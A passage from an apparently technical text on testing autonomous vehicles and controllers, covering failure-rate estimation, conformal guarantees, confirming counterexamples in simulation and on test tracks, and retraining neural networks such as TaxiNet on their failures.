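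The program returns a failure and a measure of its likelihood, which helps engineers decide what to fix first. This measure isn't the total failure probability, since many unlikely failures can together be more probable than the most likely one. Delecki and colleagues note that falsification methods, including this one, tend to converge on a single failure. As with any other optimiser, if the program finds no failure, the engineer can't quantify that result.

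### Part-X

Part-X, the method of Pedrielli and colleagues, estimates what share of the search space fails. It starts with the whole space as one box and works as follows:

1. It simulates some points in the box and fits a Gaussian process, the statistical model used in Bayesian optimisation, to their robustness values.
2. It estimates the lowest and highest values the model considers plausible anywhere in the box.
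3. If even the lowest is above zero, it labels the box as satisfying the requirement. If even the highest is below zero, it labels the box as violating.
4. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process for each half. Later samples can reverse a label.

The output is a map of the boxes and a "falsification volume" with confidence bounds. This volume is the fraction of the space where the model predicts a violation. Every part of the space has equal weight, so the volume equals the failure rate in use only if all situations are equally likely.

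Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on the fighter aircraft with automatic ground avoidance, varying its initial roll, pitch and yaw. From 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of starting orientations lead to a crash, with a 95% interval from 0.0671% to 0.0702%. Uniform sampling gave 0.0679%, with an interval from 0.055% to 0.081%, and would need roughly 70 times as many simulations to make its interval as narrow. From 2,350 feet, neither method found a crash. Part-X gave an upper bound on that share of about five in 100 million, but the researchers call this result inconclusive because the interval includes zero.

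The bounds on misclassified volume assume that the robustness value is bounded and varies smoothly within each of a set of regions, that the statistical model passes a check against held-out samples, and that the model's settings are known in advance. In practice, Part-X has to estimate those settings from the simulations.

Khandait and colleagues report Part-X's 95% bounds for the 2026 competition but decline to analyse them in depth. The random-sampling results allow a rough check on these bounds, because the share of inputs that cause a failure is about one divided by the average number of simulations needed to find one. The table compares the two for the automatic-transmission car in the fixed input format, assuming both methods drew from the same inputs.

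| Requirement | Failing share implied by random sampling | Part-X's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 5% | 12% to 28% |
| After a shift into fourth gear, no change for 2.5 s | 2% | 0 to 7.7% |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed below 50 for 8 s | 0.2% | 3.4% to 20% |
| After a shift into second gear, no change for 2.5 s | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |

Only the fourth-gear interval contains the random-sampling figure. Each random-sampling figure comes from ten trials and could be off by a factor of two, which might explain the mismatch in the first row but not the one in the third. The last row can't be right, because Part-X found violations in all ten trials.

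Part-X also reported an upper bound of zero for a requirement on the line of five cars, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations of it in eight trials. One likely reason is that the line of cars has 40 inputs in the fixed format, and 2,000 simulations can't map a space that large. The aircraft has only three inputs, yet in the competition Part-X found no crash and again gave an upper bound of zero, while other entrants found a crash in every trial. An engineer shouldn't rely on a bound of zero from this method without checking it separately by random sampling.

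### Coverage measures

Coverage measures describe how thoroughly a set of tests has explored the possible inputs. The simplest divides each feature's range into intervals and calculates the share of interval combinations that have been tested at least once. Ten features with ten intervals each give ten billion combinations, so testers often settle for covering every pair of intervals from different features, which can take only a few hundred runs. Other measures score how evenly the tests are spread, or count the neurons in a network that at least one test activates.

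Coverage is more useful for identifying untested situations than for showing that a system has no failures. A single run in a cell can miss a failure that occupies only a small part of it, and covering all pairs of conditions can miss a crash that needs three together, such as rain, low sun and a white lorry. A full grid would rule out failures only if engineers also knew a limit on how fast the robustness value can change between neighbouring points.

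The count also depends on which scenarios the tester treats as distinct. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect how the car drove.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a batch of test runs to put a probabilistic bound on the score of the next run. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) states the basic result. The engineer gives each of k runs a score that is higher for worse runs, such as the negated robustness value, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. Let r be (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If the next run is drawn independently from the same distribution, its score is at most the r-th score with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the new score is equally likely to take any of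 the k + 1 places in the order.

With 99 runs and an allowed failure probability δ of 0.05, the rank r is 95, which corresponds to the fifth-lowest robustness value. If that value is 2 metres, the next run keeps a margin of at least 2 metres with probability at least 95%. The method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ runs, which is 19 when δ is 0.05 and about a million when δ is one in a million.

With 1,500 runs, the chance that the next one is worse than all of them is at most 1 in 1,501, or 0.07%. This is lower than the earlier 0.2% because it is an average over all the batches the engineer might have drawn. For the batch actually drawn, the chance may be higher, and its 95% upper bound is again 1 − 0.05^(1/1500), or about 0.2%.

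The guarantee also averages over situations. Suppose 1% of drives are in snow, and a car succeeds in 20% of those and 99.9% of the rest. It succeeds in 99.1% of drives overall, so a guarantee of at least 95% success can hold even though the car fails in 80% of snowy drives.

A guarantee on the closed loop requires each score to cover a whole run. Successive moments within a run depend on each other, but *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) points out that separately drawn runs are independent, as the method requires. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies conformal prediction first to set the point at which a learned safety controller takes over from the usual one, and then to scores from complete runs of the combined system. The second step is necessary because switching controllers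 changes which states the system enters. The guarantee applies only to runs of that combined system from the same starting distribution, so a new controller needs new test runs.

Some researchers use conformal prediction to compute a region that should contain the system's future states. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that this region may differ greatly from the full reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter. For example, a region that contains 95% of runs can leave out a rare run in which the car swerves into the next lane.

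## Confirming and explaining a counterexample

A negative robustness value may come from a fault in the system under test, a bug in the search tool, an invalid input, or an inaccurate simulator. Engineers therefore replay the run with independent software and check that the environment model allows its inputs. They then vary the run slightly, group it with similar failures, look for the responsible component, and test the suspected cause by changing it alone.

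### Replaying the run

The falsification competition shows why the replay should be independent. Teams ran their tools on their own machines, with different versions of the simulation software, and submitted the inputs they believed violated each requirement. A separate validation program then reran those inputs. Khandait and colleagues checked that each input stayed within the permitted range, that the verdict was right, and that the reported robustness value agreed with the verdict.

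Some of FalCAuN's counterexamples failed this test, including ones for a requirement on the line of five cars. Within 30 seconds of any moment in the first 65 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach at least 8 and stay there for 5 seconds. FalCAuN used 5-second time steps for this model. Suppose the gap is at least 8 from 11 to 19 seconds into the run, and again every 20 seconds after that (from 31 to 39 and so on). This run satisfies the requirement, but a program that samples the gap only every 5 seconds never gets two good values in a row. For example, the value at 15 seconds is good, but those at 10 and 20 are bad. The program may therefore report a violation. The validator uses samples 0.01 seconds apart, so it would accept the run as safe.

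The validator can also reject a genuine counterexample. One requirement on the engine's fuel control allows throttle angles below 61.2 degrees, but not 61.2 itself. ARIsTEO found violations with angles just under the limit. When its developers exported the results, the file format rounded these angles to exactly 61.2, so the validator rejected them. The organisers had limited the precision to keep the files small. Saving 17 significant digits avoids the problem, because that is enough to restore a double-precision number exactly.

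Part-X reported counterexamples in all ten trials for each of two fuel-control requirements, and the validator confirmed none of them. Khandait and colleagues give no reason, but both requirements have the 61.2 limit, so the same rounding may be responsible. The validator doesn't yet support the fighter aircraft or the synthetic models, so nobody has independently confirmed the aircraft's reported crashes.

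### Varying and grouping failures

Once a replay reproduces the failure, the engineer changes each input slightly in both directions and runs the neighbouring cases. If most of them fail too, the failure should persist despite the small differences between a simulator and a real car. If none do, the failure is still a violation within the model, but it may depend on a numerical detail, such as the size of the simulator's time step. Rerunning the original case with a smaller step is a quick way to check whether the step size matters.

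A long search can produce hundreds of counterexamples that have only a few causes. VerifAI lists the features of each counterexample in a row of its error table, and clustering algorithms can group rows with similar values. For example, *k*-means starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each row to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The engineer can then examine one or two runs from each group instead of all of them.

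For features with a natural order, such as speed, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A direction in which the failures hardly vary can be the most informative, because it describes a combination of features that stays nearly constant across them. For features without an order, such as colour, VerifAI lists the most common values.

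These patterns are easy to overinterpret. In the braking car's three collisions, the starting distance increases by about 2.7 metres for each extra mile per hour of starting speed, with a correlation above 0.99. The correlation is also 0.89 in the three runs without a collision, so much of the pattern probably comes from the situations that the researchers chose to simulate, rather than from a dangerous ratio of distance to speed. Engineers should therefore compare the error table with a table of safe runs.

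The sampler can also create patterns. Dreossi and colleagues note that samplers guided by earlier results tend to generate similar counterexamples. If such a sampler happens to find its first crash in the rain, it may find fifty more there, and rain will look like the problem in the table even if the car crashes just as often in sunshine.

### Testing the suspected cause

VerifAI's analysis finds features that correlate with failures. To confirm a cause, the engineer has to change one feature, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the failure disappears. In the scene where an orange vehicle behind the traffic cones confused the network, the engineer would make the vehicle white and keep its position, the cones and the lighting the same. If the car being tested then avoids the crash, the colour contributed to it. Making the vehicle orange in scenes that the car handled safely shows whether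 the problem extends beyond this scene.

If the driving software behaves differently each time it runs, one replay of each version isn't enough to tell whether a change prevented the crash. A crash that happens in half of all runs will disappear half the time even if the engineer changes nothing.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose that either an orange vehicle or low sun is enough to hide the cones, and the failing scene has both. The car still crashes when either one is removed, so the engineer might wrongly conclude that neither matters. A better approach is to start from a similar scene that the car handles safely and add the two features separately, then together.

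### Replacing perception with true values

An engineer can use the same kind of test to find the responsible component. The engineer replaces the output of the camera or laser software with the true positions of the obstacles and runs the scene again. If the failure disappears, perception errors were necessary for it. If it remains, better perception wouldn't have prevented it. Compositional falsification uses an imaginary perfect network in a similar way, but does so before searching for the real network's mistakes.

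Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, confirmed and explained a counterexample using a small physical car on an indoor track. A depth sensor detected obstacles, a planner chose a path around them, and a controller followed it. With one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the car failed in four of eight runs, leaving the track twice and hitting an obstacle twice. The researchers then gave the planner the true obstacle positions, and the car completed all eight runs. If the true positions had made no difference, there would have been only about a 4% chance of all four failures occurring in the runs without them.

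This locates the fault but doesn't determine how to repair it. The researchers say that the car failed because its perception software detected obstacles late. A better sensor might prevent the failure, but so might a planner that slows down before bends. The method also requires separate components. The same study tested an end-to-end system, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. Such a network has no list of obstacles to replace.

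### From the simulator to the test track

Everything so far can happen inside a simulator, where a confirmed counterexample may still be an artefact of the simulation. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how well simulated results carry over to a real car. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and wrote a Scenic program in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Three features varied:

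- The pedestrian started 7 to 15 seconds after the car.
- The pedestrian walked 4 to 7 metres before hesitating.
- The hesitation lasted 1 to 3 seconds.

The requirement was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a run can violate the requirement without a collision. VerifAI simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2% were unsafe.

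With only three features, the researchers could plot the results and pick out groups by eye. They chose two failures (F), three marginal cases that were safe but close to failures (M), and two cases surrounded by other safe ones (S). They ran these seven cases on the track with a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The pedestrian was a dummy on a motor-driven platform. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

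| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Both simulated failures happened again on the track, though not in every run. Five of their eight runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe on the track. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of unsafe simulated cases were also unsafe on the track, but that figure counts runs, and there were only two such cases.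 Two cases are too few to predict how often simulated failures happen on the track in general.

M3, the exception among the safe cases, supports the practice of checking neighbouring cases. It produced a near miss on the track, although in simulation the car had stayed farther from the pedestrian in M3 than in S1. Unlike S1, M3 lay close to failing cases in simulation.

### Why some results did not carry over

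One reason is that the track runs didn't reproduce the simulated cases exactly. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors also shifted the car's starting position. The simulator produced sparser laser data and artificial camera images, and Apollo ran on different computers in simulation and on the track.

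To separate these effects, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four of the track runs and used them to simulate each run five times. They compared the simulated and real paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two runs in position or timing. A detour of 1 metre at a single point gives a distance of 1, as does a uniform delay of 1 second. The average distances were between 5 and 11, so correcting the timings did not eliminate the mismatch. In particular, the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't fully account for a slight uphill slope.

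A small enough limit on this distance would let engineers transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road. Even the safest of the seven cases cleared the requirement by only 3.45 metres in simulation, so with a mismatch of 5 metres or more, no guarantee transfers.

The five repeat simulations also differed from each other, by 1.1 to 3.7 on average. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Some of the disagreement with the track may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, which more repeats would help to measure.

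Fremont and colleagues also replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. They attributed four to Apollo's planner, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead, and one to a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers call these causes hypothesised, because they inferred them from the recordings and didn't rerun the cases with the suspected fault corrected.

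### Newer measurements

The 2025 study of the small indoor car compared simulation with real driving in more detail by adding two intermediate setups. In "vehicle-in-the-loop" testing, the real car moves around the track but receives simulated sensor data. In "mixed reality", it receives real sensor data with virtual objects drawn in. The table shows how many runs failed.

| Driving system and setting | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
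|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate components, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Separate components, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation produced a false alarm in the top row and missed real failures in the next two. In the top row, replacing simulated motion with real motion left all five failures in place, but replacing the simulated images with mostly real ones removed them, so the images caused the false alarm. The simulated motion was also inaccurate, with the car travelling 30% too far in a straight-line test, but this error didn't cause the false alarm. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that their simple simulator may have exaggerated the gap, and nobody has shown that the results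 apply to full-size cars.

Few other studies measure whether verdicts carry over from simulation to reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 papers on the gap between the two. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 compared sensor data or the performance of perception software. Better images don't necessarily change how a car drives, but a small timing error can reverse the verdict when the car is near its braking limit. The review calls for matched simulated and physical runs that report both kinds of disagreement.

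Replaying counterexamples on a track can show only which of them are false alarms. To find failures that the simulator misses, engineers also have to test some cases on the track that passed in simulation, as Fremont and colleagues did. Trying a second simulator is cheaper than track testing, but the 2026 review points out that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with reality.

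### Using an unrealistic counterexample

A counterexample that wouldn't occur on a road can still reveal a real fault, depending on which part of the simulation is unrealistic. If the planner received correct positions and still drove into a pedestrian, crude graphics didn't cause the collision, because the planner doesn't process images. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, similarly said that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception.

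If the scene is impossible, such as heavy rain on a road with dry grip, the counterexample exposes a mistake in the environment model. Engineers need to correct the model before attempting a proof, because no proof can succeed while the model allows that run.

A simple physical test can help check a doubtful perception failure. For the orange-vehicle failure, an engineer could spend an afternoon photographing an orange car parked behind real cones. If the network detects the cones in the photographs, the failure probably came from the simulated images. The same false alarm is more harmful when estimating how often the car crashes, because it would be counted as a real failure.

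## Retraining on counterexamples

Once engineers have traced a failure to a network, they can add the situations it got wrong to its training data and train it again. Researchers usually organise this as a loop:

1. Search for counterexamples to the current network.
2. Label each one with the output the network should have given.
3. Choose which counterexamples to add to the training data, and how many.
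4. Train the network again, either from scratch or by continuing from its current weights.
5. Test the new network on situations that played no part in its training.
6. Stop if the network is good enough or has stopped improving. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Simulated pictures don't need to be labeled by hand, because the program that places a car in the picture also records its position. Failed runs of a controller are harder to label, because they show what the controller did but not what it should have done. Engineers need an expert, such as a slower controller with more information, to supply the right action.

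When a whole run fails, it may also be unclear which of its pictures to add to the training data. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examines this problem for TaxiNet, an aircraft taxiing system. The aircraft sometimes stayed on the runway even when the network's estimate was far off, and sometimes left it after small errors built up. An engineer who adds only the pictures with the largest errors will therefore miss some that contribute to failures and include some that are harmless.

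Variety among the counterexamples also matters, because training on fifty near-copies of one failure helps little more than training on one. In step 4, continuing from the current weights is quicker than starting again, but it is more likely to damage what the network already does well.

### Whether the loop ends

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the loop as an optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the network's weights, J(θ) for a measure of how badly it does its ordinary job, and f(θ, x) for a score that is negative when the network violates the specification on input x. The aim is to

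minimise J(θ), subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every permitted input x.

The condition has to hold for infinitely many inputs, so each round solves an easier problem in which it has to hold only for the counterexamples found so far. The method then searches for an input on which the new network fails and adds it to the list.

The loop of finding a counterexample and retraining on it can go on forever. Suppose the network is a single number θ that must be at least as large as every x from 0 to 1, and each repair picks the smallest θ that covers the counterexamples found so far. The search may return x = 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 and so on, so that θ gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. A search for the worst violation would return x = 1 first, and one repair would be enough. A safety margin also works. If each repair sets θ to 0.01 above the latest counterexample, the loop ends after at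 most 100 repairs.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear models and for single neurons of the common ReLU type. They also show that it may never end for a ReLU network whose permitted inputs are unbounded. They leave the question open for full networks with bounded inputs, which is the usual case, but they did not encounter an endless loop in their experiments. Verifiers that stopped at the first violation led to faster repairs than verifiers that looked for the worst one, because each round took less time. Falsifiers, which are faster still, often shortened repairs further.

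The detector, the flight controller and the taxiing system described below had no verifier in the retraining loop, so their developers had to use test results to decide when to stop.

### A car detector

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues tried the loop on squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around the cars in a picture. They generated the pictures by pasting one to three cars onto a road background and varying 14 quantities, including the cars' positions and the brightness. After training on 1,500 pictures, the network had 98% precision (the share of its boxes that match a car) and 98% recall (the share of cars it finds) on 750 other pictures from the same generator.

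A picture counted as a counterexample if precision or recall fell below 75%. The researchers collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four samplers, added half of them to the training set and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they trained another network with conventional augmentation, in which they cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original pictures. The table shows average scores on five test sets of counterexamples.

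| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 72% |
| Altered copies of training pictures | 65% | 76% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 74% | 86% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling, kept a minimum distance apart | 75% | 86% |
| Counterexamples from Halton sampling | 76% | 85% |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 76% | 78% |

Retraining on counterexamples raised precision about three times as much as retraining on altered copies did. Cross-entropy sampling, which increasingly samples near failures it has already found, improved recall much less than the other samplers did. Halton sampling did well on both precision and recall, which the researchers attribute to the variety of its images. However, it took 92 seconds to find each counterexample, compared with 30 for random sampling.

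These gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary pictures. The test sets contain only pictures that the original network got wrong, so a network retrained for any reason would probably get some of them right. The comparison also lacks a control that adds 750 new pictures from the generator without checking whether the network fails on them, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing failures from the benefit of having new pictures. The TaxiNet study did include such a control.

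Choosing counterexamples more carefully can reduce the number needed. The researchers looked for patterns in the error table and found that the network often failed on unusual car models and cluttered backgrounds. When they limited the search to these patterns, 10,000 tries produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 from random sampling. Adding 250 of these pictures helped almost as much as adding 750 found at random.

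They also ran the loop for three rounds with random sampling. In each round they tried adding counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% and 50% of the original training set, and carried the best network forward. The best proportion was 17% in the first round, 50% in the second and 17% in the third, so the experiment provides no general rule for how many to add.

Collecting the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The researchers stopped a fourth round after more than 50 hours. They regard the growing difficulty as an informal sign of increasing assurance. The share of pictures that failed in each round would have been a clearer measure, because with random sampling it directly estimates the failure rate.

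### Learning from the start of a failed run

*Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* (Roy, Smolka and colleagues, 2020) applied the retraining loop to a controller. Seven simulated aircraft start from random positions and have 50 time steps to form a V. A network learns to imitate an expert, a planning program that uses the positions and velocities of the whole group. The expert takes 1.7 seconds to compute each step, and the network takes 1.5 milliseconds. After ordinary training, the network succeeded in 90.08% of 10,000 runs.

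The researchers took the first k states of each failed run, ran the expert for 50 steps from each of them, and added the results to the training data. They left out the last states because those result from a series of bad decisions that a better controller wouldn't make. They used more than the first state because, if the network makes its mistake at the tenth step, an expert starting from the beginning may never pass through that state, and its run would then contain no example of what to do there.

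Each new network was tested on a new batch of 10,000 starting positions, and retraining stopped when the success rate no longer rose. The rate reached 93.04% with k = 10, 94.95% with k = 30 and 95.16% with k = 35. Part of the benefit of a larger k may come from more data, since k = 35 added nearly three times as much as k = 10.

Another network, trained on as much data but without the failed runs, reached only 90.51%, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement over ordinary training. The network that had learned from failures also did better in larger groups than either network had trained on. With 15 aircraft, it succeeded in 84% of runs, compared with 75% for the other.

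The researchers ran the loop four times, and each time the last two rounds had exactly the same success rate. Two independent batches of 10,000 runs would match only about one time in a hundred, so the last round may not have used a new batch.

### TaxiNet

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway, for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. A camera on the right wing takes pictures, from which a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes one full cycle of falsification, diagnosis and retraining on TaxiNet, using VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane.

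Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, or always (deviation ≤ 1.5). To create more varied tests, the researchers let the aircraft start up to 8 metres away, which would violate that formula at once. For these runs, Fremont and colleagues weakened it to

eventually₀₋₁₀ always (deviation ≤ 1.5).

In words, the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds.

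A Scenic program varied six features:

- the distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres;
- the distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres on either side;
- the heading, up to 30 degrees off;
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm;
- the type of cloud, from six options;
- the amount of rain, which the program allowed only with suitable clouds.

The researchers chose these ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time. They had also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but removed it after finding that it made hardly any difference. Boeing's engineers didn't say at first which pictures they had used for training, so the testers couldn't target known gaps in them.

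The researchers drew more than 4,000 situations at random. The aircraft met the weaker requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

### Finding TaxiNet's faults

There were only six features, so plotting the robustness value against each one was enough to show several patterns. The aircraft did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along. This was because, as the airport map shows, another runway crosses at about 1,450 metres, and the pictures from there show no clear centreline or edge markings.

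The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, the aircraft did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. The researchers noticed in the pictures that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and crosses it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. Too much light couldn't explain the 2 pm result, because the aircraft did very well at noon, the brightest time.

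They tested this explanation by fixing the aircraft's position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day. Performance rose and fell sharply through the afternoon, but these swings disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator.

The researchers then replayed the failures using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller was not at fault and it made sense to retrain the network.

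### Three ways to retrain it

The researchers trained three new networks with the same settings and the same number of training examples as before. For the first, they drew new situations from the Scenic program they had used for testing and took one picture of each. For the second, they did the same with Halton sampling, which spreads the situations more evenly.

The third set had more pictures from the places where the network was weak. Half came from the 400 metres around the intersection and 35% from the first 400 metres of the runway, compared with 20% each in the broad set. The share from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 metres fell from 40% to 10%.

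| Training data | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Broad new data | 82% | 3.9% |
| Broad new data, Halton-sampled | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted towards failures | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from new training pictures that covered a broad range of situations rather than concentrating on counterexamples. Training on them also removed the network's dependence on clouds and time of day. The same program generated the new training pictures and the test pictures, so the network trained on the same mix of situations it was tested on, which makes these results less surprising.

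With about 4,000 runs per network, chance can shift each success rate by a little over a percentage point, so 83% is not clearly better than 82%. The share of runs in which the aircraft left the runway fell from 3.9% to 0.6%, a drop far too large to be due to chance in the test runs. But Fremont and colleagues report only one result for each kind of training set, and a second network trained on similar data might have given somewhat different figures.

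The weighted network had the best overall score because it improved near the intersection, where it rarely left the runway but still tended to stray several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway it did worse than the networks trained on broad data, so the Halton version would suit an airport without a crossing runway better. The researchers say a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

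A cross-entropy search automatically found nearly the same trouble spots that the hand-set weights emphasised. After around 1,200 runs of the network trained on broad data, the search was drawing 79% of its samples from 1,400 to 1,600 metres and 16% from 1,200 to 1,400.

### Why concentrating on failures can hurt

In a separate experiment, Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on broad data, enlarged its training data by 20% with one of three kinds of picture, and trained it for 20 more passes.

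| Added pictures | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (the network before further training) | 82% |
| More from the broad program | 85% |
| From the failures that the cross-entropy search had learned | 82% |
| From the runway intersection only | 73% |

Retraining on pictures chosen for their connection to failures improved the network less than retraining on ordinary pictures, and retraining on pictures of the worst trouble spot made it worse than before.

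One reason may lie in how training works. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the training set. If a share qᵢ of the pictures comes from situation i, and the average error there is Lᵢ(θ), training minimises

q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + …

The network uses the same weights θ in every situation, so a change that reduces the error at the intersection may increase it elsewhere. The intersection pictures came from a 200-metre stretch, a tenth of the runway. Adding them brought that stretch's share of the training set to a quarter. A change that cut the error there by 3 units would then lower the training average even if it raised the error everywhere else by 0.9. But if aircraft were spread evenly along the runway, the same change would raise the average error by about 0.5.

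The intersection pictures may also have been bad training examples. Where the markings are hidden, a picture contains little information about the aircraft's position, so the network may learn to rely on a background detail that is misleading on the rest of the runway.

Neither explanation is complete. The weighted set that produced the 86% result also took about a quarter of its pictures from the same 200 metres, and it had far fewer pictures of the middle of the runway than the enlarged set. But the weighted network was trained from scratch, and its data included extra pictures of the start of the runway. The drop to 73% may therefore have come from continuing to train a finished network, or from bad luck in a single training run. Other versions of this approach worked no better for Fremont and colleagues than generating a larger training set from scratch.

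Retraining on its failures did help the V-formation controller. It may have avoided TaxiNet's problem because the new data came from many different starting positions and included the expert's action for each state.

Engineers can add pictures of a rare situation without giving it more influence on training by weighting each picture, as in importance sampling. The weight is the situation's share of the pictures the system sees in use divided by its share of the training set. In TaxiNet's enlarged set, pictures from the intersection stretch would have a weight of 0.4 (0.10/0.25) and all others 1.2 (0.90/0.75). A higher weight for the intersection pictures may be right if failures there are more dangerous, but engineers should choose it deliberately.

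### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a neural network learns new ones. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital robot that can reach its patient from everywhere except the kitchen. After retraining, the robot can reach the patient from the kitchen, but it now drives dangerously in the patient's bedroom.

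The car detector shows signs of the same problem. After two rounds, the best network had a precision of 86% on the counterexamples held out for testing in the first round. All four networks from the third round scored lower on them, between 71% and 84%, even though their training data still included the first round's training counterexamples. Their precision on the ordinary test set stayed above 98%, so an engineer who checked only that score would have missed the decline.

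The usual remedy for regressions after retraining is to keep a permanent collection of earlier failures, with some in the training set and others in a separate test set. Engineers run every new version on the test set and investigate any case that used to pass and now fails. They should do the same with cases that have always passed, since retraining can break those too and a collection of failures would not include them.

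### Overfitting to the failures and the simulator

A repair may work only on the kind of failure it was designed for. *DeepProv* (2025) presents a method that repairs image classifiers by changing individual nodes. The method raised accuracy on adversarial images by about 55% on average, but a repair for one type of attack only partly protected against others.

A retrained network may also learn features specific to the simulator. TaxiNet's new training pictures all came from X-Plane, so the network may have learned how X-Plane draws shadows and could still fail on real ones. The car detector's training and test pictures also came from one generator, and Dreossi and colleagues leave real pictures to future work. Mixing real photographs into the training data helps, as does varying the simulator's textures and lighting. The most direct check is to test the retrained network on real pictures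 of the conditions in which it failed.

Results from one location may not hold at another. In the 2024 study of TaxiNet, researchers trained a second network on morning and night pictures from three runways to recognise pictures likely to lead to a failure. When tested on evening pictures, it was right about 95% to 99% of the time on the same three runways and about 95% on a new one at Newark, but only 82% to 85% at San Francisco. The researchers also found failures at night, when TaxiNet's network couldn't detect the centreline. Fremont and colleagues could not have found these, because their Scenic program covered only 6 am to 6 pm.

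### Reusing the test scenarios

Testing a network on the counterexamples used to train it mainly shows that it has memorised them. Dreossi and colleagues avoided this by setting half of the counterexamples aside for testing. But a separate test set also becomes less reliable if engineers keep using it to choose between versions of the network.

Suppose ten retrained networks all have a true success rate of 86%, and an engineer tests each on 400 random runs. By chance, the best of them will score about 89% on average. If the engineer picks that network and reports its score, the score will overstate its performance by about 3 points, even though none of the 400 runs was in the training data.

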